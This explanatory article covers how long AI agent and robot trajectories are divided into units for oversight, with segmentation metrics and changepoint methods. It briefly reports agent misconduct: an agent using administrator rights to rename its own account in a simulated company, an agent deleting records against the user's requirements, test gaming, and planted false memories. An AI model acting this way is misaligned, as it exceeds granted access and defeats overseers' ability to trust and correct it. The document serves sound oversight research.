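# Dividing long agent trajectories into units for oversight

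## What does it mean to divide an agent's behavior into units for oversight?

An AI agent is a system that takes an action, observes the result and decides what to do next, until its task ends or someone stops it. Agents that run on language models edit files, execute commands and send messages, while robots move their joints. Oversight means reading the record of an agent's behavior in order to approve, reject, score or report it. The overseer is either a person responsible for the agent or a model working for that person. Many records are now too long for anyone to read in full, and automated reviewers tend to miss more as a record gets longer. Overseers therefore review records in pieces, and someone has to decide where one piece ends and the next begins.

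*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), a paper largely from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a run in which a language-model agent had to produce a machine-learning paper from a research brief. The main agent made 554 tool calls, which are requests to a program outside the model, such as to run a command or open a file. It also launched 79 sub-agents and received 57 messages from a human operator. The run generated almost 13 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. At three words to four tokens and 250 words a minute, reading them all would take about 650 hours. Most coding sessions are far shorter, and logs of several hundred calls are uncommon but not extraordinary. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) found a median of 25 tool calls in 4,265 sessions from 43 developers, but one session in ten had more than about 176 and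 one in a hundred had more than about 1,438. *AgentLogs* (2026), a collection of 28.5 million tool calls by cloud agents on the code-hosting site GitHub, has an average of 45.6 per session.

The other record comes from a two-armed robot. In *FineART* (Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues, 2026), human operators steered such a robot through 151 tasks, from picking up and placing objects to handling cloth and assembling things with tools. The control loop runs 50 times a second, and 14 numbers describe the joints and grippers at each tick. One minute produces 3,000 ticks and 42,000 numbers, plus video from four cameras.

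An overseer can usually learn little from a single step, such as a directory listing or a robot's 14 joint readings. The final result leaves out too much, since a score hides abandoned strategies and attempts to game the test, as Pilditch and colleagues point out. Some choices also look harmless until someone compares them with the task. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that drops incomplete records from a dataset. This may be reasonable, but it can change which population the analysis represents, and the user would want to know. To judge the deletion, an overseer needs to see it together with its result and the user's requirements, but doesn't need most of the rest of the trajectory.

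### Terms and notation

A trajectory is the full ordered record of what an agent observed and did in a run. For language-model agents many evaluators say "transcript", which AISI's *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* defines as a log of the task instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls and the outputs of the tools. In symbols,

τ = (s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, s₂, …, aₙ, sₙ)

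where s₀ is the situation at the start, aᵢ is the agent's i-th action and sᵢ is what the record shows after it. A step is the smallest recorded element, the pair (aᵢ, sᵢ): one tool call with its result, or one control command with the readings that follow. The letter s stands for "state", which flatters most logs. They hold what the agent observed, and sometimes less than that. The logs that Zhu and colleagues collected from the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, for instance, contain the models' reasoning only in encrypted form.

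A segment is a run of consecutive steps that someone treats as one piece. A boundary is the point between two steps where one segment ends and the next begins, and a segmentation is a set of boundaries that divides the whole trajectory:

0 = b₀ < b₁ < … < bₖ = n

Segment j then holds steps bⱼ₋₁ + 1 through bⱼ, and each step falls in exactly one segment. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) imposes the same rule when it instructs a language model to cut trajectories by subgoal, the intermediate result that a segment is meant to achieve. The model must keep every recorded action in its original order, including mistakes and loops. This matters to an overseer because a tidier account of the run would leave out the mistakes and loops.

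A trajectory of n steps has n − 1 gaps between steps, and each gap either holds a boundary or does not, so the trajectory has 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible segmentations. For the research agent's 554 tool calls, that number has 167 digits. The record alone does not determine which segmentation to use, and every method adds some further criterion.

Even the value of n depends on what is counted. The coding sessions in *SWE-chat* (2026) contain about 2 million tool calls but 11.6 million logged events, because the log also counts progress messages, return values and reasoning traces. Zhu and colleagues define a step as one call to the language model together with all the tool calls it produces. *Counsel* (2026) uses "spans", each a single call to a model or a tool. Sun and colleagues join each tool call to its matching result. This is useful in practice because, as *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic,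 Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) warns, cutting a log at fixed lengths can separate an action from its result and spoil the evaluation of both.

The unit of review is whatever an overseer judges at one time. It is usually a segment, but it can be a single step, a session or a group of runs. It need not match how the log is divided, since an overseer may read a log in twelve segments and give one verdict on the whole. Granularity is how coarse the segments are, and people set it differently even for similar behavior. The median segment lasts 8.6 seconds in *FineART* and 3.5 seconds in ABC-130K, the robot dataset of *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026), although the arms move at similar speeds. At those lengths, a minute of robot work is about seven segments in *FineART* and about seventeen in ABC-130K. *FineART* attributes the difference to what the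 labels describe. Its own labels tend to cover a small sequence such as stacking, while those in ABC-130K often mark a single grab or pass.

An episode is a stretch of behavior with a defined start and end, after which the environment or the task is reset. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes an episode, which is one complete attempt at a task, from a session, which is a period of interaction whose limits are set by the interface. One session may contain several episodes or none. An agent that saves its state can also carry a single episode across several sessions, so someone who reviews one session at a time may never see a whole attempt.

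### Two senses of "continuous"

People call agent behavior continuous for two unrelated reasons, and each causes its own trouble.

Some signals have no discrete steps. A robot's joint angles change smoothly, and a recording of them has 3,000 ticks per minute only because of the sampling rate. *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (Kroemer, Niekum and Konidaris, 2020) describes handling objects as a hybrid system that behaves smoothly within each of several modes and changes abruptly between them, often when the robot makes or breaks contact. A gripper closing on a cup is therefore a plausible boundary. Tool-call logs don't have this difficulty because each call has a recorded start and end.

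Some agents run with no natural end. Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, distinguishes episodic tasks from continuing ones. In an episodic task, such as a game of chess, the interaction ends in a terminal state, the environment returns to a starting state, and the next episode begins independently of how the last one went. A continuing task has no such end. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists traffic control and data center cooling as examples, and *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) adds inventory management, where nobody can reset the world to its starting state. The textbook also treats "trajectory" and "episode" as synonyms, which is fine as long as every run ends in a reset.

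Whether a task is episodic or continuing is partly the designer's choice. Balancing a pole on a moving cart is episodic if each attempt counts separately, and continuing if a fall is just a penalized event in one long run. The choice can change how an agent behaves. Wan and colleagues trained standard algorithms on simulated robots and Atari games, both in the usual episodic form and in a version where rewards after a reset still counted. In that version, the algorithms learned behavior that earned more reward but caused more frequent resets, a tradeoff the episodic form gives them no reason to make.

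The reset matters for oversight because it limits what an overseer has to know. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) explains that when an agent forgets everything between tasks, a designer can reason about safety one episode at a time. If the prompt is clean and the tool calls are authorized, the agent is behaving well. This argument fails once the agent keeps memories, credentials or commitments. An attacker can plant a false memory during an ordinary conversation, and it may take effect long afterward. An overseer who uses the session as the unit would see an innocuous note in one session and an unexplained action in another. Ding and colleagues define an always-on agent by this kind of persistence, whether or not it runs every second. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) considers the extreme case, an agent with one uninterrupted lifetime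 that has to infer for itself which earlier events still matter. Anyone reviewing such an agent must make the same inference, because the last boundary, bₖ = n, marks only the point at which someone chose to examine the trajectory.

### Choices that every method makes

A segmentation can be flat or nested. In a nested one, every coarse boundary is also a fine boundary, so each large segment is made up of whole smaller ones. Kroemer and colleagues give the example of cleaning a house, which includes doing the dishes, which includes grasping a plate, which itself has phases. Coding agents' work already comes in sessions, user requests and steps, but the middle level is often of little use. The median session in Zhu and colleagues' data contains a single request, so cutting at user requests leaves at least half of all sessions undivided. Delegating to sub-agents adds further levels that a flat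 log doesn't show. In the research run that Pilditch and colleagues studied, sub-agents generated 89% of the tokens, close to 150,000 each on average, yet each can appear in the main agent's log as little more than an instruction and a reply.

Another choice is whether to place boundaries after the run or during it. A method that works on finished transcripts, as *Transect* does, can use the whole trajectory. During the run, a method has only the steps so far, so it must either wait for more evidence and place the boundary late, or place it immediately and risk being wrong. A monitor meant to stop harmful commands faces this tradeoff because it has to act before the run ends.

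A method can set boundaries by looking for places where something changes within one run, or for stretches that recur across many runs. *Transect* falls between the two. It divides each run separately but takes its labels from a fixed list that the user draws up for a whole family of evaluations, which makes the labels comparable between runs. The drawback of a fixed list is that behavior nobody anticipated ends up under the nearest available label.

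Finally, the pieces may be contiguous or not. *When Does Overlap Help?* (2026), a study of memory for language-model agents, groups steps that mention the same account number or use the same tool, even when other work separates them, and lets one step belong to several groups. Sun and colleagues group an agent's activities by the task they serve and keep the original order within each group. Strictly speaking, neither method produces a segmentation, but the groups can serve as units of review. Such a unit gathers scattered evidence on one matter but leaves out the steps in between, which sometimes explain what the agent did.

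### Four uses of a unit of review

When an overseer approves actions before they happen, the unit is a proposal, which may be one command or a plan for many. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent reject 3% of single permission requests and 39% of plans. The company suspects that many people approve single requests by reflex. The size of the unit probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because most single commands are routine and users may reject a plan over matters of taste as well as safety. The figures therefore do not show that people catch more harm in plans. A plan is also only a forecast of what the agent will do, and if the agent departs from it, the overseer has approved something that never took place.

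Finding a fault after a run requires a unit that links cause to effect, and the two are often far apart. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Faults entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the visible symptom appeared a median of 67% of the run later. If a 100-step run with both of those values were cut into ten equal segments, the fault would enter in the second and the symptom would appear in the ninth. Wang, Wen and colleagues therefore record each fault as a causal chain through the trajectory, which may branch. (They call this an "episode", a usage unrelated to resets.) Their statistics cover task failure rather than misconduct, but their running example has some of both. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code.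 It used administrator rights to rename its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited for the remaining 81 turns. An overseer who read only the last stretch would see the agent waiting for a reply but would miss the renamed account and the misdirected question.

Scoring an agent's behavior for training requires units that can be linked to outcomes. A benchmark task usually ends with a test that passes or fails. Real conversations with a coding agent can go on indefinitely, and it is unclear which part deserves credit for a good result. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides 38,241 such conversations into 151,837 segments, each running from a user's message to the point where the agent declares itself finished. It then traces code in the final product back to the segments where it was written. Although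 the segment boundaries are easy to find, only 4% of segments received a label this way.

Comparing many runs requires a unit that means the same thing in each. *InconLens* (2026) lines up the actions of several runs as they pass through the same stage, which makes repeated attempts, missing steps and detours easier to see. *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (2026) stretches or shrinks every run to a common timeline, and separately counts how often one tool follows another. A common timeline takes little work and can be applied to any log, but it matches runs by proportion, so the halfway point may fall during testing in one run and during reading in another. Matching by stage avoids this problem if the runs share the same stages.

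### Where the methods come from

Most methods for dividing a trajectory come from five fields. Statistics contributes changepoint detection, which looks for times when the properties of a signal shift. Reinforcement learning contributes the option, a skill made up of a policy for acting, the states where it can start and a rule for when it stops. Finding the options in a trajectory also divides it into units. Computer vision researchers have long trained models to cut video into actions. Psychologists who study event perception test where people see one event end and another begin, which gives the other fields human judgments to compare their results with. Engineers developed software tracing to follow a request through many programs. Its logs record the start, end and parent of every operation, so some boundaries are already marked before anyone analyzes the logs.

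## What makes one way of dividing a trajectory better than another?

Researchers usually grade a segmentation by comparing it with boundaries people have placed. This comparison is less reliable when those people disagree, and the result also depends on how the score counts near misses and extra boundaries. Even a perfect match shows only that a method divides a run as people would, which may not help someone looking for faults.

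### How people divide what they watch

*Task and Observer Skill Factors in Accuracy of Assessment of Performance* (Newtson, 1977) describes a method Newtson introduced in 1973. Viewers watch a film of someone doing something ordinary and press a button whenever they think one meaningful action ends and a different one begins. Earlier researchers had asked viewers to describe the actions aloud or to sort cards describing them afterward. The button records each judgment as it happens and makes viewers easy to compare. Newtson told some viewers to mark the largest actions that seemed natural and others to mark the smallest. In a second experiment, people watched a tape of an actor assembling a model of a molecule. Those whose tape included 30 seconds of unexpected behavior divided the rest of the tape more finely.

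*Event Perception* (Zacks, Speer and colleagues, 2007) proposes event segmentation theory to explain when people see a boundary. In this theory, a viewer keeps a working model of what is happening and uses it to predict what comes next. As long as the predictions hold, the model stays fixed and takes in little new detail. When prediction error jumps, the viewer drops the model, takes in more of the scene to build a new one, and experiences the change as a boundary. The paper's example is a man scraping plates at a sink. Each plate is much like the last, so the viewer predicts well until the man runs out of plates. Then the movement stops repeating, and knowing his goal no longer helps the viewer predict what he does next.

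Where an observer sees boundaries depends on what they know, because knowledge shapes their predictions. Zacks and colleagues point out that a baseball fan expects the players to run off the field at the end of an inning, while a newcomer may be surprised by it. Similarly, an engineer and a layperson may divide a coding agent's log differently.

Prediction error is a good clue to where people will see a boundary, but later studies suggest it is probably not the whole explanation. *Multiple event segmentation mechanisms in the human brain* (Nguyen, Etzel and colleagues, 2026) compared a computer model that places a boundary when its prediction error rises with one that does so when it becomes less certain about what will happen next. Each helped to predict where people saw boundaries in four videos of everyday activities, even after controlling for the other, and uncertainty was the stronger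 predictor. *Prediction error is out of context* (Güler, Serin and Günseli, 2025) argues that the stability of the surrounding context structures memory more than prediction error does.

People also divide activity on several levels at once, and these levels are roughly nested. When viewers segment the same film twice, once coarsely and once finely, their coarse boundaries tend to fall close to fine ones. According to the studies that Zacks and colleagues review, a coarse boundary also tends to come just after the nearest fine boundary rather than just before it, as it would if people were marking the end of a group of smaller events.

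### How far people agree

People agree fairly well on where boundaries fall but poorly on how many there are. Nguyen and colleagues put the reliability of human boundary judgments at about 0.6, where 1 would be perfect. They conclude that a model could explain at most about 36% of the variation in those judgments. Their own two models together explained about 20%.

People can disagree widely about how many boundaries a sequence contains. *Large language models can segment narrative events similarly to humans* (Michelmann, Norman and colleagues, 2023) uses data from 205 people who listened to a seven-and-a-half-minute story and pressed a key at each boundary. One listener marked 3 boundaries and another marked 86. The average was 26, but only 19 points had enough presses to count as a consensus. Newtson describes an explanation from a 1963 experiment in which people divided a filmed sequence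 by sorting cards. They agreed closely at some points and varied widely at others, mainly because they had chosen units of different sizes within the same hierarchy of goals and subgoals.

Boundaries that more people mark also tend to be more prominent. In *The relationship between event boundary strength and pattern shifts*, a separate group rated the strength of each boundary in a film, and the ratings rose with the number of viewers who had marked it. A reference segmentation that records each boundary only as present or absent therefore loses information, so it would be better to record the share of people who marked each one.

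Psychologists often measure a person's agreement with a group in this way, by correlating that person's boundaries with the share of other people who marked each moment. The number of button presses limits how high or low the correlation can go. *Dynamic data visualizations as events*, a study of how people watch changing maps, therefore rescales it:

agreement = (r − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

Here r is the observed correlation, and r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest correlations possible with that number of presses. The result runs from 0 to 1.

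Computer vision researchers study a similar judgment called generic event boundary detection. *Temporal Action Segmentation* (Ding, Sener and Yao, 2022) defines it as finding the moments in a video that people perceive as boundaries, without naming the events on either side. A change of action, subject or surroundings can count as a boundary. This gives annotators another way to disagree, since one may mark a change of scene while another waits for the action to finish.

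Language models can do the button-press task on text. Michelmann and colleagues told GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to copy a story and start a new line at each new event. They compared segmentations by Hamming distance, the share of sentence breaks at which two segmentations disagree. GPT-3's distance from the consensus averaged 0.26, compared with 0.28 for people hearing the story for the first time. After a second hearing, people did about as well as the model.

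This comparison is weaker evidence than it sounds. The reported distances imply that the story has 94 sentence breaks, at most 19 of which are consensus boundaries. Someone who marked no boundaries would therefore be only about 0.20 from the consensus, closer than either GPT-3 or the average listener. Another test in the paper provides better evidence. GPT-3's boundaries matched the consensus more closely when the sentences were in their original order than when their order was shuffled.

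*Event Segmentation Applications in Large Language Model Enabled Automated Recall Assessments* (Panela, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) instead used the correlation with a group, which gives no credit for marking no boundaries. Twenty people divided three stories of about 1,500 words each into large events. GPT-4 and LLaMA 3.0, a freely available model from Meta, did the same 20 times at each of three randomness settings. At the two lower settings, individual readers agreed more closely with GPT-4's average than with the average of the other readers. LLaMA 3.0 placed too many boundaries at every setting and matched readers less well than they matched one another.

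Panela and colleagues then showed 11 new readers GPT-4's boundaries mixed with decoys placed near the middle of events. The readers were confident that GPT-4's boundaries were real, but they gave the decoys an average rating close to zero, the midpoint between rejection and acceptance. Asking people to approve a boundary is therefore a more lenient test than asking them to place one. Both models are also old now, and the stories came from a memoir written to be easy to follow, whereas a tool log has no narrator to signal that a scene is over.

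### Scores for comparing two segmentations

With a human segmentation to serve as the reference, the simplest scores count boundaries. Precision is the share of the method's boundaries that match a human boundary, and recall is the share of human boundaries that the method found. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An exact score counts a method's boundary as correct only if it is in the same place as a human one. A score with a tolerance also counts boundaries a few steps or seconds away, but each human boundary can be matched only once. Otherwise a method could get extra credit by placing several boundaries around the same spot.

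B-cubed, written B³, looks at steps instead of boundaries. Researchers devised it for deciding which words in a text refer to the same thing, and it works for any grouping. Take a step i, and let M(i) be the method's segment that contains it and H(i) the human segment that contains it. Then:

B³ precision = the average over all steps of |M(i) ∩ H(i)| / |M(i)|

B³ recall = the average over all steps of |M(i) ∩ H(i)| / |H(i)|

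Precision is the share of a step's segment that belongs with that step, and missing cuts lower it. Recall is the share of everything belonging with the step that its segment contains, and extra cuts lower it.

The remaining scores come from research on video, where each segment usually carries a label such as "pour milk". Frame accuracy is the share of frames with the correct label. The segmental edit score ignores timing and compares the two lists of labels in order. It counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list into the other, e, and divides by the length of the longer list:

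edit score = 100 × (1 − e / length of the longer list)

F1 at an overlap threshold compares whole segments. The overlap between two segments is the number of frames they share divided by the number that at least one of them covers. A predicted segment counts as correct if it has the same label as a human segment and their overlap exceeds the threshold, commonly 10%, 25% or 50%. If several predicted segments fall within one human segment, only one of them can count as correct.

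Some methods produce segments without labels. Ding, Sener and Yao explain that researchers then match the method's groups of frames to the human labels in whatever way gives the largest total overlap. Any unmatched group counts as background.

### A 12-step example

Suppose a person divides a 12-step run into three segments, with boundaries after steps 4 and 9. Method A finds both boundaries and adds one after step 2. Method B places its boundaries after steps 5 and 9. Method C leaves the run whole. The methods don't label their segments, so the last four rows of the table pair each segment with at most one human segment and treat steps as frames.

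| Score | A: extra cut | B: cut one step late | C: no cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary F1, exact | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Boundary F1, tolerance of one step | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B³ F1 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Frame accuracy | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Edit score | 75 | 100 | 33 |
| F1 at 25% overlap | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| F1 at 50% overlap | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0 |

Method A has a boundary recall of 1 and a precision of 2/3, because two of its three cuts are right, so its exact boundary F1 is 0.80. Its B³ precision is 1 because each of its segments lies inside a single human segment. Its average B³ recall is 10/12, or 0.83, because it splits steps 1 to 4, which belong together, into two equal halves. This gives a B³ F1 of 0.91. Method B gets only one of two boundaries exactly right, but its B³ precision and recall are both 0.87 because only step 5 is in the wrong segment. Method C makes no cuts,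 so its B³ recall is 1, but its B³ precision is 0.35.

A does better than B on two of the scores and worse on five. Exact boundary F1 treats a cut that is one step off as a complete miss but penalizes an extra cut relatively lightly. The edit score has the opposite bias. It would still give B 100 if the first cut came after step 7, because the three segments would still be in the right order. B³ gives C more than half marks even though C makes no cuts. Hamming distance is even more generous to C, rating it as good as B, because each disagrees with the person at two of the 11 gaps.

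Frame accuracy has a different weakness in that it can stay high even when a method gets the boundaries wrong. If a method labels every step correctly except step 7, the mistake splits the middle segment into three pieces. Frame accuracy is still 0.92, but the edit score falls to 60. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) point out in *Action Segmentation with Mixed Temporal Domain Adaptation* that long segments also count for more. In one cooking video in *OTAS* (Li, Xue and Xu, 2023), a method missed more than 80% of the boundaries and still had a frame accuracy of 57%, because cutting fruit took up so much of the video.

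The tolerance in a boundary score needs the most care. Li and colleagues criticize the custom of accepting any boundary that misses the true one by up to 5% of the video's length, which is 15 seconds in a five-minute video. On recordings of people making salads, cutting each video into equal pieces without looking at its content scored 78 under this rule and beat every real method, including their own at 71. With a tolerance of two seconds, equal pieces scored 23 and their method scored 53. The 12-step run has the same problem. Cuts after steps 4 and 8 divide it into equal thirds, and they earn a perfect score with a tolerance of one step. Any boundary score with a tolerance should be reported with the score for equal pieces.

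We can't tell from any score whether A's extra cut is a mistake, because the person might well have put a boundary after step 2 if they had also marked finer ones. Granularity made a large difference when Michelmann and colleagues used GPT-3 to divide a 25-minute story into events. GPT-3 produced 139 events, compared with 30 in the human consensus. Asking for "long" events reduced the number to 76 and brought the result closer to the consensus. A fair comparison therefore requires either adjusting the two segmentations to a similar granularity or using a reference with several levels. It also helps to report precision and recall separately, because an extra cut can separate an action from the reason for it, while a missing cut gives the overseer a longer segment to read.

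### Agreement is a different standard from usefulness

Natural boundaries may help human reviewers. Zacks and colleagues describe an experiment in which viewers remembered a film better if commercials came at event boundaries, and worse if they came elsewhere. In another, removing short stretches around the boundaries harmed memory of a film, while removing stretches between boundaries did not. Newtson, who worked on judging the performance of army trainees, found that some observers judged more accurately than others partly because they were better at dividing what they saw. He concluded that this skill is necessary for accurate judgment but not quite sufficient.

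A division can be more useful for oversight even if it agrees less with human segments. Suppose the 12-step run is a data analysis in which the agent drops incomplete records, as in the earlier example. In steps 1 to 4 it reads the data and the user's requirements, which say to keep every record. It deletes the incomplete records in step 5, fits a model in steps 6 to 9 and writes a report in steps 10 to 12. A person might reasonably group the deletion with the modeling it prepares for, as the human segments do. Method B groups it with the requirement it violates, so an overseer who reads one segment at a time is more likely to catch the violation with B, despite its exact boundary F1 of 0.50. Method C also keeps the deletion and the requirement together, and 12 steps are few enough to read at once, so C may be the best choice here even though its boundary score is zero.

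The human reference may not even be the division other people prefer. Li and colleagues asked 33 volunteers to rank five segmentations of each of 20 cooking videos without telling them which was which. On a scale where 5 means always ranked first, the researchers' method averaged 3.33 and the human annotation 3.17. The difference is small, but the annotations had visible flaws. For example, they put taking a knife and smearing butter in separate segments, but taking a knife and cutting a bun in the same one. The volunteers were judging what looked right, so their ranking also measures agreement, not how well a segmentation helps people find faults.

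The size of the units can also affect what people conclude about the person they are watching. In Newtson's 1973 experiments, viewers who marked the smallest actions drew more conclusions about the actor's lasting traits than viewers who marked the largest, and were more confident in their judgments, though not necessarily more accurate. Zacks and colleagues report that one later study supported the finding about traits and another did not. If the effect carries over to agents, two overseers who read the same behavior in units of different sizes could form different opinions of the agent.

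### Testing whether a unit helps an overseer

A useful unit is one that an overseer can judge with the context supplied. To test this, a developer can give one reviewer the unit and the context the real system would show, such as the task instructions and a summary of earlier steps, and give a second reviewer the whole run. The unit fails if the first reviewer cannot decide, or reaches a different verdict from the second because something was missing. The test includes the context because it can make up for a poorly placed boundary. In the data analysis above, the human segments work well if the user's requirements appear beside each one.

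Each unit, together with that added context, must also fit the reviewer's capacity. A sensible-looking number of segments can still leave each one far too long. The main log of the research agent described earlier, excluding its sub-agents, held about 1.4 million tokens. Twelve equal segments would each hold close to 120,000 tokens, or about six hours of reading. An average can hide segments that are too long, so a method's longest segments matter more than its typical ones. The number of segments also matters, because the reviewer must make a new decision about each one. Capacity may vary within a run. Newtson suggested that people use the coarsest units that still let them follow what is happening, and shift to finer ones when something surprises them.

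A method should divide similar runs in similar ways, or an overseer can't compare them. The easiest check is to divide the same record several times. When Michelmann and colleagues repeated their test with GPT-3's randomness set to zero, the results still differed at up to 5% of sentence breaks in one story and up to 10% in another. A harder check is to divide two runs that do the same work but differ in irrelevant details such as file names. A method that passes the first check can still fail this one. The annotators who treated the knife in two different ways made this kind of error. If a method makes it with agent logs, a difference between two runs may come from how they were divided rather than from what the agents did.

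Finally, a reviewer has to be able to recognize a fault from a single unit. Testing this requires runs with known faults and, for each fault, a list of the steps a reviewer must see together to recognize it. The share of faults whose steps all fall within one unit is an upper limit on the share that a reviewer with no other context can recognize. Leaving every run whole would score 100%, so the figure means little unless the units also fit the reviewer's capacity. Reviewers may also miss a fault even when one unit contains all its steps. If Zacks and colleagues are right that people take in less detail while events go as predicted, a harmful command in a routine stretch would be easy to miss. The developer therefore also has to count how many faults reviewers find and how often they raise false alarms. The results apply only to the kind of fault tested. A segmentation that keeps a coding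 error with the failed test it caused may still separate a misleading message from the evidence that it was untrue.

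## Can a change in the signal show where one unit ends?

People tend to see a boundary where events stop being predictable. Changepoint detection looks for something similar, a shift in a recorded signal. It needs one or more numbers for each step, such as a joint's speed or the length of a tool's output, but no labels or knowledge of the task. The user still has to decide how large a shift counts as a boundary.

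### A price for each boundary

A common way to decide is to charge for every boundary. Let C be a cost that measures how much the signal varies within a segment. With squared-error cost, C is the sum of the squared differences between the segment's values and their average, so a segment of identical values costs nothing. For a division into k segments, the total is

C(segment 1) + … + C(segment k) + β × (k − 1)

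and the method picks the boundaries that make this total smallest. The penalty β is the price of one boundary. If β were zero, putting every step in its own segment would cost nothing, and no other division could beat it.

Suppose the penalty β for a cut is 20 and the signal is 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 5. The average is 2.5, so without a cut the squared error is 6 × 2.5² = 37.5. A cut after the third value reduces the error to zero, and the total is just the penalty of 20, so the method makes the cut. Now suppose the signal drifts upward through 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Without a cut, the squared error is 17.5. The best single cut, again in the middle, leaves an error of 2 in each half, and the penalty brings the total to 24. The method therefore makes no cut, even though this signal also rises by 5.

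β has no natural value. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, mention two conventional choices for costs based on how probable the data are under a statistical model: 2p and p × ln n, where p is the number of parameters each extra changepoint adds to the model and n is the number of steps. With squared-error cost, β also depends on the units of measurement. Recording a joint angle in degrees instead of radians multiplies every cost by about 3,300, so the same β allows far more cuts.

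### Finding the cheapest segmentation

Trying all 2ⁿ⁻¹ segmentations is impossible for a long record, but a dynamic program can find the cheapest one without doing so. Let F(s) be the lowest total for the first s steps. The last segment has to begin somewhere, say just after step t, and everything before it should already be divided as cheaply as possible. This gives

F(s) = the minimum over all t < s of [F(t) + C(t + 1, s) + β]

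where C(t + 1, s) is the cost of one segment running from step t + 1 to step s. The program starts from F(0) = −β, which cancels the charge for the first segment, since no boundary comes before it.

In the step signal, F(1), F(2) and F(3) are all 0. At the first 5, keeping all four values together gives a total of 18.75 and cutting before the 5 gives 20, so the program still makes no cut. At the second 5, the two totals are 30 and 20, so the program places a boundary after step 3. It stores the best t for each s, and tracing these back from the last step recovers all the boundaries.

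This procedure checks every pair of t and s. That is quick for a log of a thousand tool calls, but an hour of robot control at 50 ticks a second contains 180,000 ticks and about 16 billion pairs. Killick and colleagues reduce the work with a pruning rule, and call the result PELT, for Pruned Exact Linear Time. For squared-error cost, the program can permanently drop a starting point t as soon as

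F(t) + C(t + 1, s) ≥ F(s)

This works because adding a cut never raises the squared-error cost before the penalty. If t meets the rule at step s, any later segmentation whose last boundary is at t could do at least as well with its last boundary at s. In the example, the program can drop t = 1 at step 5, because F(1) + C(2, 5) is 25 and F(5) is 20. Other cost functions may need a constant added to the left side of the rule. Pruning does not change the answer. Killick and colleagues prove that the expected running time grows only in proportion to the length of the record under certain conditions, mainly that changepoints keep occurring as the record gets longer. In the worst case, the program prunes nothing and is as slow as it would be without pruning.

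An exact search such as PELT can find segments that a simpler one misses. Binary segmentation, an older and usually faster method, looks for the best single cut, then repeats the search inside each half. It stops when no single cut lowers the total, which is the error within segments plus a penalty β for each cut. Take the signal 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 5, 0, 0, 0 with β = 20. The total is 50 with no cuts and 57.5 with the best single cut, so binary segmentation leaves the signal whole. PELT finds that two cuts together bring the total down to 40, and it separates the middle three steps. If an agent briefly departs from routine and then returns, an overseer would probably want to see the departure as its own segment. On seven years of wave heights in the North Atlantic, PELT found 17 changes in volatility, while binary segmentation found only 6, none of them between 2008 and 2012.

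### Placing boundaries while the run continues

In the step signal, PELT needed the second 5 before it preferred a cut. A monitor working during the run has to judge the first 5 before the second arrives. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, calculate at every step how probable each possible run length is. The run length r is the number of steps since the last changepoint. Let w(r) be the weight on run length r before a new value arrives, and let f(r) be the probability density that the data in that run give to the new value. The update is

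new w(r + 1) = w(r) × f(r) × (1 − H)

new w(0) = the sum over all r of w(r) × f(r) × H

In the first line the run continues, and in the second it ends. H, the hazard, is the assumed chance that a run ends at a given step. It is 1/λ if runs last λ steps on average and are equally likely to end at every step. Dividing the new weights by their total turns them into probabilities.

With a constant hazard, the probability that a run has just ended is H, whatever the latest value was. Evidence for a boundary appears only when the next value fits a new run better than the old one. For example, suppose λ = 250, which Adams and MacKay used for measurements from a drilled well, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and segment averages are spread around 0 with a standard deviation of 5. In the step signal, the probability of a boundary after step 3 is 0.4% before the first 5 arrives, 87% once it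 has arrived and 99.8% after the second 5. The result for the drift is much less definite. After all six values, the probability that no boundary has occurred is about 51%, and no single boundary has a probability above 23%.

Later values can change how likely each past step is to be the start of the current unit, so every past step remains a possible start and the computation grows with the length of the trajectory. Adams and MacKay suggest discarding possible starts whose combined probability is negligible, and *Bagel* (2026) speeds up long monitoring by merging hypotheses. *ARCADE* (2025) keeps a limited set of possible changepoint histories in a robot's controller. The controller averages their predictions, so it does not have to commit to one boundary.

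CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a simpler online method from the 1950s. It adds up small deviations until they become too large to ignore:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − κ)

Here zₜ is how unusual step t is and κ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The method raises an alarm when S passes a threshold. If κ is 0.5 and every step after a change has a z of 1, S reaches 5 after ten steps, although no single step looks alarming. A lower threshold gives earlier alarms but more false ones. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring deployed language models as this tradeoff. The alarm comes later than the boundary, which people usually estimate as the last step at which S was zero.

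### What engineers measure on robots

The simplest signal on a robot is velocity. Arms often pause between movements, so an engineer can cut where the velocity reaches or crosses zero. Noise near zero can produce many false crossings, so the velocity usually needs smoothing first. Pauses also don't always mark a new stage of the task, since a person guiding the arm by hand may stop to change grip.

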